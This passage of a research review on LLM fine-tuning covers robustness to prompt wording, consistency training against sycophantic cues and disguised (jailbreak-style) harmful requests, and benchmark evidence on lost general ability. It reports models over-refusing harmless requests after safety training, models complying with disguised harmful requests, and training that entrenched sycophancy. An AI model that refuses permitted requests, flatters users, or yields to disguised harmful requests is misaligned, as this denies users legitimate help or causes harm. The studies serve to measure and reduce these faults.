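The significance tests in both reports resample test questions but not training runs, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. Small differences in the table, such as the 0.9 points between All Shuffled and One-at-a-Time on Llama 8B, are therefore weak grounds for choosing a method. The evidence for using several templates rather than one is stronger, because the benefit appears in both reports and for both model families.

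No method came close to eliminating sensitivity to wording. In the thesis, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the untrained Qwen3 8B averaged 0.660 with four worked examples in the prompt, which was better than single-template SFT (0.634) but worse than the best training method (0.673). The examples came from the test datasets, which gave this approach an advantage, but it still did worse than SFT on the other three models.

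### Bad wordings and bad pairings

Sadrieh found that slightly more than half of the per-example brittleness came from the pairing of a wording with a question, not from wordings that were bad throughout, so a team couldn't remove that part by finding the bad wordings and avoiding them. Sadrieh compared the best-to-worst gap for whole tests with the average gap for individual questions to calculate the share that no ranking of wordings could explain. For example, if the gaps were 0.23 and 0.50, that share would be 1 − 0.23/0.50, or 54%, which was also the average across the four models and 11 datasets.

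The share was over 70% on ANLI, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. HellaSwag was also the only dataset on which merging did not give the lowest variance.

A high share can arise even when wordings don't interact with questions in complicated ways. Suppose one wording of a WiC question makes the model lean towards "yes" and another makes it lean towards "no". The first helps on questions whose answer is "yes" and hurts on the others, and the second does the reverse. If the two have the same overall score, the share is 100%, even though each wording shifts the model in the same direction on every question. Correcting the lean might then be enough.

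Guessing also raises the share. A model that guessed at random among three labels, on 1,000 questions with 15 wordings each, would get nearly every question right under some wordings and wrong under others. Its overall scores would differ by only about five points across wordings, so the share would be around 95%. Some of the high figures for ANLI may reflect how hard ANLI is for small models.

### Why PPCL and CoIN fell short

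PPCL and CoIN both did well in their original tests, but in Sadrieh's comparison they rarely beat All Shuffled. CoIN's original test was easier, which explains part of the difference. Yan and colleagues further trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples from 25 datasets, with two wordings of each instruction, and CoIN's accuracy averaged 2.5 points higher than that of ordinary SFT on the same data. The test instructions were new, but the models had already been trained on the tasks, whereas Sadrieh's test tasks were new. CoIN's gains were also clearer for typing errors, replaced words and strings of random characters than for full paraphrases, and Sadrieh's templates mainly changed the phrasing and structure.

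CoIN also did poorly on new questions from the training tasks, so new tasks don't fully explain its results. On those questions, the 1B Llama averaged 0.649 with CoIN and 0.705 with All Shuffled. One possible reason is that ordinary SFT on about five wordings already provided most of the available benefit, leaving less for CoIN to add than in the original experiment, which used two wordings. Sadrieh also used CoIN's recommended settings without tuning them.

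Another weakness of CoIN is that it compares internal states at the last token of the target, when the model's input already includes the correct answer. The loss separates questions with different answers, so a model may be able to lower it just by representing that answer. This would not help it choose an answer from the prompt alone.

Sadrieh's measurements fit this explanation. He subtracted the average similarity between different questions from the similarity between wordings of the same question. At the end of the target, this difference was 0.74 to 0.79 for CoIN and at most 0.06 for the other methods. At the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, CoIN's advantage almost disappeared. On the 1B Llama, CoIN's difference was 0.21, compared with 0.26 for One-at-a-Time.

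Sadrieh tried the obvious correction, comparing states at the end of the prompt, on the two small models. The difference at that position rose to 0.61 on both, but neither accuracy nor stability improved, and the small Qwen3 model's average score fell by 4.4 points. Bringing equivalent prompts closer together relative to other prompts was therefore not enough to make the answers more stable.

PPCL's penalty worked on familiar tasks but did not carry over to new ones. On the 1B Llama, the divergence between wordings at the start of the answer was as follows:

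| Method | Training tasks, new questions | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| All Shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| All-in-One-Batch | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

Simply training on several wordings removed most of the divergence on familiar tasks, and PPCL removed only a little more. On new tasks, PPCL had the highest divergence of the four. Single-template SFT had the lowest, even though it was less accurate and had a higher per-example variance. A model that is equally unsure under every wording can have similar output probabilities each time, so low divergence is a poor guide to stable, correct answers.

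PPCL also uses the All-in-One-Batch schedule, so comparing it with All Shuffled measures the combined effect of the schedule and the penalty. In the thesis, PPCL had a higher average score than All-in-One-Batch on three of the four models but a lower variance only on Llama 8B. The penalty seems to have improved accuracy more often than consistency, although it was designed to improve consistency.

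These results do not rule out other consistency penalties. Sadrieh did not test the method of Sun and colleagues, who trained a soft prompt with a similar penalty and narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new instructions.

### Robustness to small changes in format

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making models robust to small changes in prompt format. The study used three model families and also tested the methods on data unlike the examples they were built on. According to Sadrieh and Štefánik, the methods included PPCL and training on several prompts, but most are applied when the model is used and leave its weights unchanged.

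A ranking of methods from one of these comparisons may not hold in the other, because changing the separators in a prompt leaves the words of the request intact, while Sadrieh's templates change the phrasing and the order of the parts. In Brittlebench, padding and paraphrasing affected Qwen 3 and GPT-5 very differently, which is a reason to test both kinds of change.

### The Taylor-expansion account

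Weight gradients show how wordings compete during training. Liu and Chu use a different kind of gradient to explain why a finished model answers two equivalent prompts differently. They treat the model as a function that turns an internal state h into the log probability of a particular next token y. For two prompts with states h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

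where g is the gradient of the log probability with respect to the state at h₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the difference:

|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The right-hand side is small if the two states are close together or if the output barely depends on the state. But the bound can be loose because it doesn't account for the direction of the difference. If g is (0.3, 0.4) and the states differ by (4, −3), the bound is 0.5 × 5, or 2.5, but the predicted change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3, or zero.

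Liu and Chu acknowledge two main limitations of this account. First, it assumes that the states are close enough for a straight-line approximation to work. This is doubtful in later layers, where they found that the states of equivalent prompts had moved far apart. Second, the analysis covers only one token, usually the letter of the correct option, so it does not describe how differences build up over a long answer.

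They tested the account with 12 templates on 500 questions from each of several datasets. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. This is weak support because no family had more than three models, and the Llama family had only two, so a straight line would fit its results perfectly whatever they were.

Liu and Chu's causal test is stronger evidence that the distance matters, because forcing two states to match reduced sensitivity. Sadrieh's failed correction to CoIN does not contradict this result, because CoIN only made equivalent prompts more similar relative to other questions, while Liu and Chu removed the difference between two given prompts entirely. A team cannot do that for wordings it has not seen, so the test does not show that training a model to bring states together will work on new wordings.

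Liu and Chu also measured how far different changes to a prompt moved the model's internal state. Reordering words moved it further than replacing a word with a synonym. In open-ended requests to Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved it most, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. If distance is a fair guide to risk, training data with only light paraphrases covers just the mildest of these changes.

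In nearly all their models, the template also explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. This is compatible with Sadrieh's finding that many failures depend on the pairing of wording and question. A template that raises the score of "yes" on every question produces both results, because it makes some answers right and others wrong. Raw scores can also all rise or fall by the same amount without changing any probabilities, so templates may affect actual answers less than this measurement suggests.

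## Experiments that train a model on its own answers

Most of the experiments so far took their targets from labelled datasets. A model that already answers well when nothing in the prompt misleads it can supply the targets itself. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), to make models less responsive to cues.

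### How BCT works

The model first answers a clean prompt, which contains no cue, and the researchers keep that answer as the target. They then add a cue to the prompt and fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the cued version. The loss is the usual cross-entropy:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x_cued, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here y is the original model's answer to the clean prompt, so only the source of the target differs from ordinary SFT.

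Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give an example in which the clean prompt asks for 2 + 2, with 4 as option A and 5 as option B. The cued prompt adds "A math expert usually answers (B)." Suppose the model picks A with a probability of 0.95 on the clean prompt and 0.40 on the cued one. The target is A because the model chose it on the clean prompt, and the loss on the cued prompt is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. If training raises the probability to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05 and the cue no longer has any effect. Nobody needs to check that A is correct, but if the model had answered B to the clean prompt, BCT would have trained it to answer B with the cue as well.

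Resisting a cue is related to handling a rephrasing, but differs in that a cue adds content the model has to learn to disregard. Training can go too far and teach the model to disregard relevant information that a user adds to a question. BCT also needs a clean version of the prompt to produce the target. With two wordings of the same request, neither is the clean version, so there is no obvious reason to use the answer to one as the target for the other.

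### The original experiments on GPT-3.5

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 pairs made from multiple-choice questions. Half the targets included step-by-step reasoning. The cue was always a user's suggestion about the answer, phrased in one of 64 ways. The suggested option was chosen at random, because if it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to rule out the user's suggestion. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions, also with GPT-3.5's own answers, to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

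Further training on a model's own answers might change its behaviour even if the training prompts contain no cues, so the experiment included a control model trained on clean prompts and the model's own answers to them, with the same instruction data. The table shows the effect of each cue on questions from datasets not used in training, averaged over eight training runs. For most cues, the effect is how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer with the cue than without it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it is how often the answer changed.

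| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Black square next to an option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Misleading pattern in examples of bets | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Wrong answer attributed to the model | 33% | 32% | 25% |
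| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and that of the untrained cues by an average of 37%. The average effect of the untrained cues fell by 16 points. The control accounts for 5 of these, so most of the transfer came from the cued prompts. When training used a single version of the suggestion instead of 64 paraphrases, the reduction on untrained cues was only 20%. The amount of cued data mattered less than the variety of wording, since 2,000 cued examples among 100,000 training examples still gave a reduction of 34%.

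The transfer was weakest for arguments and for the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest that a model may copy flawed reasoning from an argument, which is a different fault from favouring a named option. Reordering the options adds no text that a model could learn to ignore. Transfer may also depend on the model. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained two open models against misleading arguments and tested them on much harder questions. BCT reduced the average effect of untrained cues on Llama 3.1 8B but not on GPT-OSS 20B.

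The side effects on GPT-3.5 were mostly small. Accuracy on clean prompts was 62.9% before training, 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% in the control. The score on MT-Bench, which tests instruction following, hardly changed. The clearest loss was on tasks where the correct response looks like a mistake, such as repeating a sentence exactly, errors included. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% in the control. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model learned to ignore instructions that merely seemed misleading.

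BCT did not make GPT-3.5's answers more consistent when questions were reworded. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of GPT-3.5's answers to each set. Entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and 1.16 bits if they split seven, two and one. The average was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 afterwards, for both BCT and the control. Some of the paraphrases added typing errors or irrelevant context, so the test covered more than rephrasing. The results give no sign that resistance to one kind of cue carries over to changes of wording.

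### Fresh and stale targets

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested BCT on newer models and gave a further reason to use a model's own answers. Developers often reuse SFT datasets from one model to the next, and the answers in them can become stale in two ways. Specification staleness means the answers follow outdated guidelines, for example about what to refuse. Capability staleness means an older, weaker model wrote the answers, so training on them may make a better model worse.

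BCT avoids specification staleness because its targets are the model's own answers to clean prompts. In a summary of the work, Irpan and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants refusals to be more straightforward. The developer would have to regenerate the targets in a fixed dataset, whereas BCT's targets reflect any change in the model's answers the next time they are generated.

Fresh targets come from the model itself, so they reproduce its current faults. For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only examples in which the model had behaved safely on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained models to agree with users, then found that several kinds of consistency training strengthened this habit more often than they weakened it.

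Whether fresh targets also protect a model's abilities is a question for experiment. Irpan and colleagues tested Gemma 2 with 2 and 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. They compared BCT with three other methods:

- SFT on stale data used the same kind of cued prompts, but an older model wrote the targets.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained on pairs of answers to a cued prompt. It raised the probability of the model's answer to the clean prompt relative to the probability of its answer to the cued one.
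- Activation consistency training (ACT), which they introduced, matched the model's internal states instead of its answers.

### Matching internal states

ACT trains the internal states for the cued prompt to match those that the original model had for the clean prompt. The loss is

L = average over l and t of ‖h(l, t, x_cued) − h₀(l, t, x_clean)‖²

where h is the state of the model in training at layer l and token t, and h₀ is the state of the original model, which stays fixed. The average covers only the run of tokens with which both prompts end, because training on all positions made the models behave erratically. ACT needs no written answers, so it has no targets that could go stale.

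Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying internal states from the clean prompt into the model while it processed the cued one. This raised the share of questions on which Gemma 2 2B avoided a wrong suggested answer from 49% to 86%. Copying at one layer raised it only to 65%. Without any cue, the model got about 39% of the questions wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time by chance, so 86% is close to the highest share anyone could expect.

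ACT reached only 64% on this model, so training produced less than half the gain that copying did. This fits the earlier evidence, from Liu and Chu's causal test and Sadrieh's changes to CoIN, that forcing internal states to match improves stability more than training a model to bring them together.

A model can also learn to give matching answers without having matching internal states. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its internal states for clean and cued prompts moved further apart, but it resisted suggestions about as well as when they trained it with ACT instead.

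### Resistance to suggested answers

For these tests, the stale targets came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested for an MMLU question, with its accuracy on the unmodified questions in brackets.

| Model | Before | SFT, stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.8% (52.8%) | 72.0% (60.9%) | 64.0% (58.6%) | 61.7% (61.6%) |
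| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 70.3% (77.3%) | 71.9% (77.2%) | 82.4% (77.7%) | 80.0% (78.7%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 64.0% (65.3%) | 66.1% (65.3%) | 73.3% (66.5%) | 74.0% (66.0%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 73.0% (79.7%) | 72.5% (82.9%) | 80.1% (83.3%) | 79.5% (82.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 81.4% (66.4%) | 73.0% (89.6%) | 86.7% (87.8%) | 89.2% (89.1%) |

BCT made every model more resistant to suggestions. It maintained or raised accuracy on the four Gemma models but lowered Gemini's by 1.2 points. ACT did about as well overall. DPO was the most effective method on the smallest model, but it made Gemini more likely to follow suggestions than before.

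Gemini lost the most accuracy from training on stale data, falling 24 points to 66.4%. That is close to the score of GPT-3.5, which wrote the training targets and got about 68% on a sample of MMLU questions in the experiments by Chua and colleagues. This looks like capability staleness, but the Gemma 2 results don't fit that explanation as well. Gemma 2 2B had the second-largest loss even though it was weaker than GPT-3.5 to begin with, and Gemma 2 27B lost nothing even though it was stronger. Another model's answers may do harm because they are unlike what the trained model would write, whether or not they are worse.

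This comparison has two weaknesses. First, Irpan and colleagues report the best run from a range of learning rates for each method, and their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. Second, the test used only wrong suggestions, and they describe the suggestions in their training data as wrong too. A model that had learned to reject whatever the user suggested would score very well. Later controlled tests examine in more detail what BCT teaches.

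### Harmful requests

Irpan and colleagues also used BCT to stop models from complying with disguised harmful requests. The clean prompt was the plain request, and the cued prompt was the disguised version. They kept only requests that the model refused when plain and fulfilled when disguised, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. The stale targets came from the previous generation of the same model family, so they were much less outdated than the answers from GPT-3.5.

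They measured compliance with harmful requests on two tests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. Two others, XSTest and WildJailbreak, measured how often the models answered harmless requests that look alarming. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Harmful, ClearHarm | Harmful, WildguardTest | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
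| SFT, stale data | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT cut compliance on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, nearly all of which it had answered before training. It answered fewer XSTest requests too, but that drop was smaller and could be due to chance, since the test had only 86 requests. The harmless requests in both WildJailbreak and XSTest were chosen to look harmful, so the model would refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests. Both tests recorded only whether the model refused, not how good its answers were.

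The side effect was smaller on the Gemma models. BCT lowered the share of WildJailbreak requests they answered by 3 to 8 points and the share of XSTest requests they answered by at most 3.5 points. On ClearHarm, BCT reduced compliance to 2.1% and 3.5% for the two Gemma 2 models, to 11.0% for Gemma 3 27B and to 33.7% for Gemma 3 4B.

Fresh targets had no consistent advantage over stale ones here. On Gemini, BCT reduced harmful compliance more than stale data did but caused more unnecessary refusals. On both Gemma 3 models, the reverse was true. With the 27-billion-parameter model, stale data reduced compliance on ClearHarm to 6.1%, compared with 11.0% for BCT, but the model answered only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 89.4% for BCT. The two kinds of target may therefore have differed in how cautious they made the models, but not in how well they taught them to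 tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Fresh targets had a small advantage in general ability, with MMLU accuracy 0.5 to 1.6 points higher after BCT than after SFT on stale data. However, Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU after BCT on harmful requests, whereas its score before training, measured in the tests of suggested answers, was 90.3%. If the two measurements are comparable, BCT lowered its score by about five points, a drop that Irpan and colleagues do not discuss.

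On the Gemma 3 models and Gemini, ACT reduced harmful compliance much less than BCT did. It came closer to BCT on the Gemma 2 models, and it cut the larger one's compliance on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%. ACT rarely caused unnecessary refusals, and both Gemma 3 models answered every WildJailbreak request after it. Combining ACT and BCT on Gemini gave almost the same results as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT overall, partly because it does not require access to internal states.

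BCT did less well in a later experiment. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Gemma 3 27B with LoRA on disguised harmful requests. Its compliance rate on ClearHarm was 49% before training and 51% afterwards, although the same training more than halved the effect of suggested answers. Either the disguises or the way of updating the weights could explain the contrast with Irpan and colleagues' result, since both differed between the experiments. Gautam, Shah and colleagues also used BCT to train the model to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers, which raised harmful compliance to 87%. They think it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

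### Whether mixed data would repair the refusals

In the training data for harmful requests, every target was a refusal. A model can lower its loss on such data by refusing more disguised requests in particular, but also by refusing more in general. The toy model from the first section illustrates this. Its score now determines the probability of a refusal, and three weights represent alarming wording, a harmful aim and a disguise. Suppose the weights start at −2, 4 and −3. The model then refuses a plain harmful request with a probability of 0.88, a disguised one with 0.27 and a harmless but alarming one with 0.12.

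One training step on the disguised request, with a refusal as the target and a learning rate of 1, raises all three weights by 0.73. This raises the probability of refusing the disguised request to 0.77, but it also raises the probability of refusing the harmless request to 0.22, because both requests use the weight for alarming wording. A second step, on the harmless request with an answer as the target, lowers the refusal probability to 0.18 for the harmless request and to 0.73 for the disguised one. Repeating both steps would separate the two probabilities further.

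Irpan and colleagues likewise note that in real training, developers usually include examples that teach a model to answer harmless requests that look harmful. They left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that a suitable mixture of training data would fix the unnecessary refusals. They also report that some BCT runs on Gemini gave smaller safety gains with less loss of helpfulness.

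Results from a related method partly support this. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) trains a model to match, when given a disguised request, the output probabilities of a copy given the plain request. Llama 3 8B originally answered 80.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest. After one round of this training, it answered 75.6% if the training included harmless prompts and none if it did not. With ordinary SFT on refusals, it answered 40.4% if harmless prompts were included and 1.2% if they were not.

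But including harmless prompts in the training data did not prevent the problem over many rounds. Llama 3 8B answered only 44.0% of the harmless requests after seven rounds, even though half of its harmless training prompts resembled harmful ones. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 84.0% to 31.2% after five rounds. In each round, Akhondzadeh and colleagues searched for new disguises that still worked on the latest version of the model, which pushes it towards refusal much harder than a single pass of BCT does. Mixed data may be enough for BCT, but Irpan and colleagues did not try it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unclear how much of the 25-point loss on WildJailbreak it would recover.

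## Benchmark measurements of lost general ability

Besides causing unnecessary refusals, fine-tuning can weaken any of a model's other abilities, from writing code to replying in the user's language. To measure this forgetting, researchers run the same benchmarks with identical settings on the original and fine-tuned models and compare the scores. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a typical set of five benchmarks. Four are multiple-choice tests, scored by the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The fifth, IFEval, requires the model to write answers that follow instructions a program can check, such as a word limit.

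The measured loss of general ability depends on the choice of benchmarks. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on nine kinds of ability after fine-tuning. Most of the loss was in tests that required written answers, such as code, mathematics and IFEval, while multiple-choice scores were comparatively stable. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) reports that average general accuracy fell only from 56.1% to 55.9% after maths training with a modified loss function. But all four of its general tests were multiple choice, so they could easily have missed a loss of ability.

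A lower score also doesn't prove that an ability is gone. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found in controlled experiments that a little further training on some of the original data brought back abilities that models seemed to have lost.

### A 33-point average loss

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report some of the largest losses. They compared 19 fine-tuned models with the general-purpose models they came from. Sixteen were popular public models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, half fine-tuned for mathematics and half for coding. Tang and colleagues trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. Fine-tuning greatly improved the specialised skills. For example, average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 11.3% to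 56.0%. But scores for general ability fell by an average of 33.2 points. The table shows seven of the 11 general measurements, as percentages. The last column shows results for a remedy described below.

| Training | General ability | Original model | After SFT | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Maths | Introducing the answer in the right language | 90.6 | 50.2 | 87.5 |
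| Coding | Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Coding | Answering questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Coding | Reasoning about plans | 77.0 | 65.9 | 78.8 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Nutrition | Recognising text that isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

The average gives equal weight to each measurement, and the two nutrition measurements fell by about 76 points each. Without them, the average loss is still large, at 23.7 points.

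The nutrition models show how narrow training data can cause such a collapse. Tang and colleagues trained them for ten passes over 40,000 English meal descriptions that all used one template. The template included instructions to reply in the language of the description and to point out any text unrelated to food. But every training example was an English description of a meal, so a model could ignore both instructions without raising its loss.

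Many of the other losses also concern the form of an answer more than knowledge. In one example, a maths model had to find the remainder of a polynomial division and write entirely in lowercase. It found the correct remainder but broke the lowercase rule by calling it R.

The remedy, SFT-as-context, needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the question, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and it writes the final response. This method kept most of the new skill, scoring 53.8% on AIME 2024, and its general scores differed from the original model's by an average of 2.2 points.

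The method requires running two models for every question. It can also pass on bad behaviour. When Tang and colleagues used answers from models that other people had altered to remove their safety training, the original models' rate of harmful responses rose from 17% to 62%. Because the original model writes the final answer, its sensitivity to wording could also return, even if the fine-tuned model is stable under rephrasing.

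### Why correct training answers can do damage

The SFT loss measures only how well the model predicts the tokens in the training targets. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that helps with the training examples can also change its answers to other prompts, and the loss does not measure that change.

Even on a training prompt, the loss rewards only one way of giving the answer. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the gradient for the raw score zₖ of each possible next token as

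∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

where pₖ is the model's probability for the token and qₖ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Suppose a model answers 2 + 2 with "4" at a probability of 0.6, "four" at 0.3 and "5" at 0.1. If the target is "4", the gradients are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training therefore pushes down "four" three times as hard as "5", although "four" is correct.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning such a stylistic preference can be enough to cause wrong answers. In its mathematical model, each possible answer has a score for its meaning plus a score for its style, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. Suppose a passage is irrelevant to a query, and the model correctly scores the meaning "irrelevant" at 1.2 and "relevant" at 1.0. The training targets always express "relevant" as "Relevant" and never as "Yes",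 but they use "Irrelevant" and "No" equally often. Training might then add 0.5 to the score for "Relevant" and subtract 0.5 from "Yes", while leaving "Irrelevant" and "No" at 1.2. The model now wrongly answers "Relevant", which totals 1.5, even though the average score for each meaning is unchanged.

Liang and colleagues start from a model that makes no errors on an earlier task and has no preference between styles. They train it on a new task that follows the same underlying rule. If the targets have a stronger style preference for one meaning than for the other, and the new prompts are off-centre in a certain sense, SFT produces errors on both tasks for at least part of training. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer produces no errors on either task.

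The proof covers a simple linear classifier with exact average updates, so it does not show how much of the forgetting in language models comes from style. But the mechanism is relevant to robustness training, which usually varies the wording of the prompt but not the target, so adding more rephrased prompts would not remove a style preference in the targets.

### Distance from the original model

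Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, measured on prompts from the new task:

D = average over x of Σᵧ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

In the 2 + 2 example, two fine-tuned models might both be right 96% of the time. The first gives "4", "four" and "5" probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, which keeps the original two-to-one ratio of "4" to "four", and its divergence is 0.03. The second gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.94 and 0.04, which makes "four" much more likely than "4", and its divergence is 1.79. On this account, the second model would forget more, although both learned the task equally well.

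Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with many settings. As the new skill improved, scores on earlier abilities fell with SFT but hardly changed with reinforcement learning. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. It explained 96% in a small image classifier, where they could measure everything more precisely, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved.

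Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to run a causal test. Its task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Because each image had several correct labels, they could calculate which ones would keep the model closest to the original. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the choice of targets mattered more than the training method, at least in this small model.

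The link is weaker in other experiments. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across all models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger divergence on the new task should disrupt old abilities.

### Lower learning rates

Several researchers argue that severe forgetting often results from poor training settings. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on about 10,000 medical calculations with worked reasoning. They measured general ability with IFEval, school mathematics and coding. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the models averaged 55.8% on the medical task and 38.1% on the general tests. At 0.000001, the medical average was 2.4 points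 lower, at 53.4%, and the general average was 31.1 points higher, at 69.2%.

Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained it to use software tools, a lower learning rate with smaller batches made it score 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. On science questions, choosing the settings only for the best science score raised that score by 2.2 points but lowered scores elsewhere by 7.1 points. These results weaken the case that SFT inherently causes forgetting. They are compatible with the idea that distance from the original model matters, because smaller updates may leave the model closer to it.

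A low learning rate does not always work. Joshi and colleagues' best overall SFT settings gained 23.3 points on questions from the American bar exam but lost 9.9 points elsewhere. When they allowed a loss of at most 3 points, the gain shrank to 7.3 points.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a case in which a lower learning rate did more harm. After one pass through reasoning data, the IFEval score of Qwen3-14B-Base fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 0.00005, but to 40.5% at 0.00001. Both rates are well above those that Lin and colleagues used, so the results do not directly conflict. The model trained at the lower rate may have been partway through a change in style, since it had also learned less of the new skill. A team can't assume that halving the learning rate will halve the damage, and has to measure both the new skill and general ability.

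Measuring lost general abilities need not take many tests. Joshi and colleagues chose the same settings using three tests (MMLU, competition mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) as they did using all nine categories. They found no warning sign of lost ability in the training loss or in the size of the weight changes.

The length of the targets also affects how much general ability is lost. When Lin and colleagues trained on a shopping classification task with only the label as the target, a learning rate of 0.000005 preserved general ability about as well as 0.000001. When the targets included worked reasoning, the higher rate did more damage. They attribute this to short targets containing fewer tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Choi's robustness experiments used one-word targets, so they may have caused less forgetting than training on long answers would.

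### Other remedies

Lin and colleagues also compared several remedies on the medical task. The table gives average percentage scores on that task and on the general tests.

| Method | Medical, lower rate | General, lower rate | Medical, higher rate | General, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
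| Averaging original and tuned weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Less weight on improbable tokens (TALR) | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

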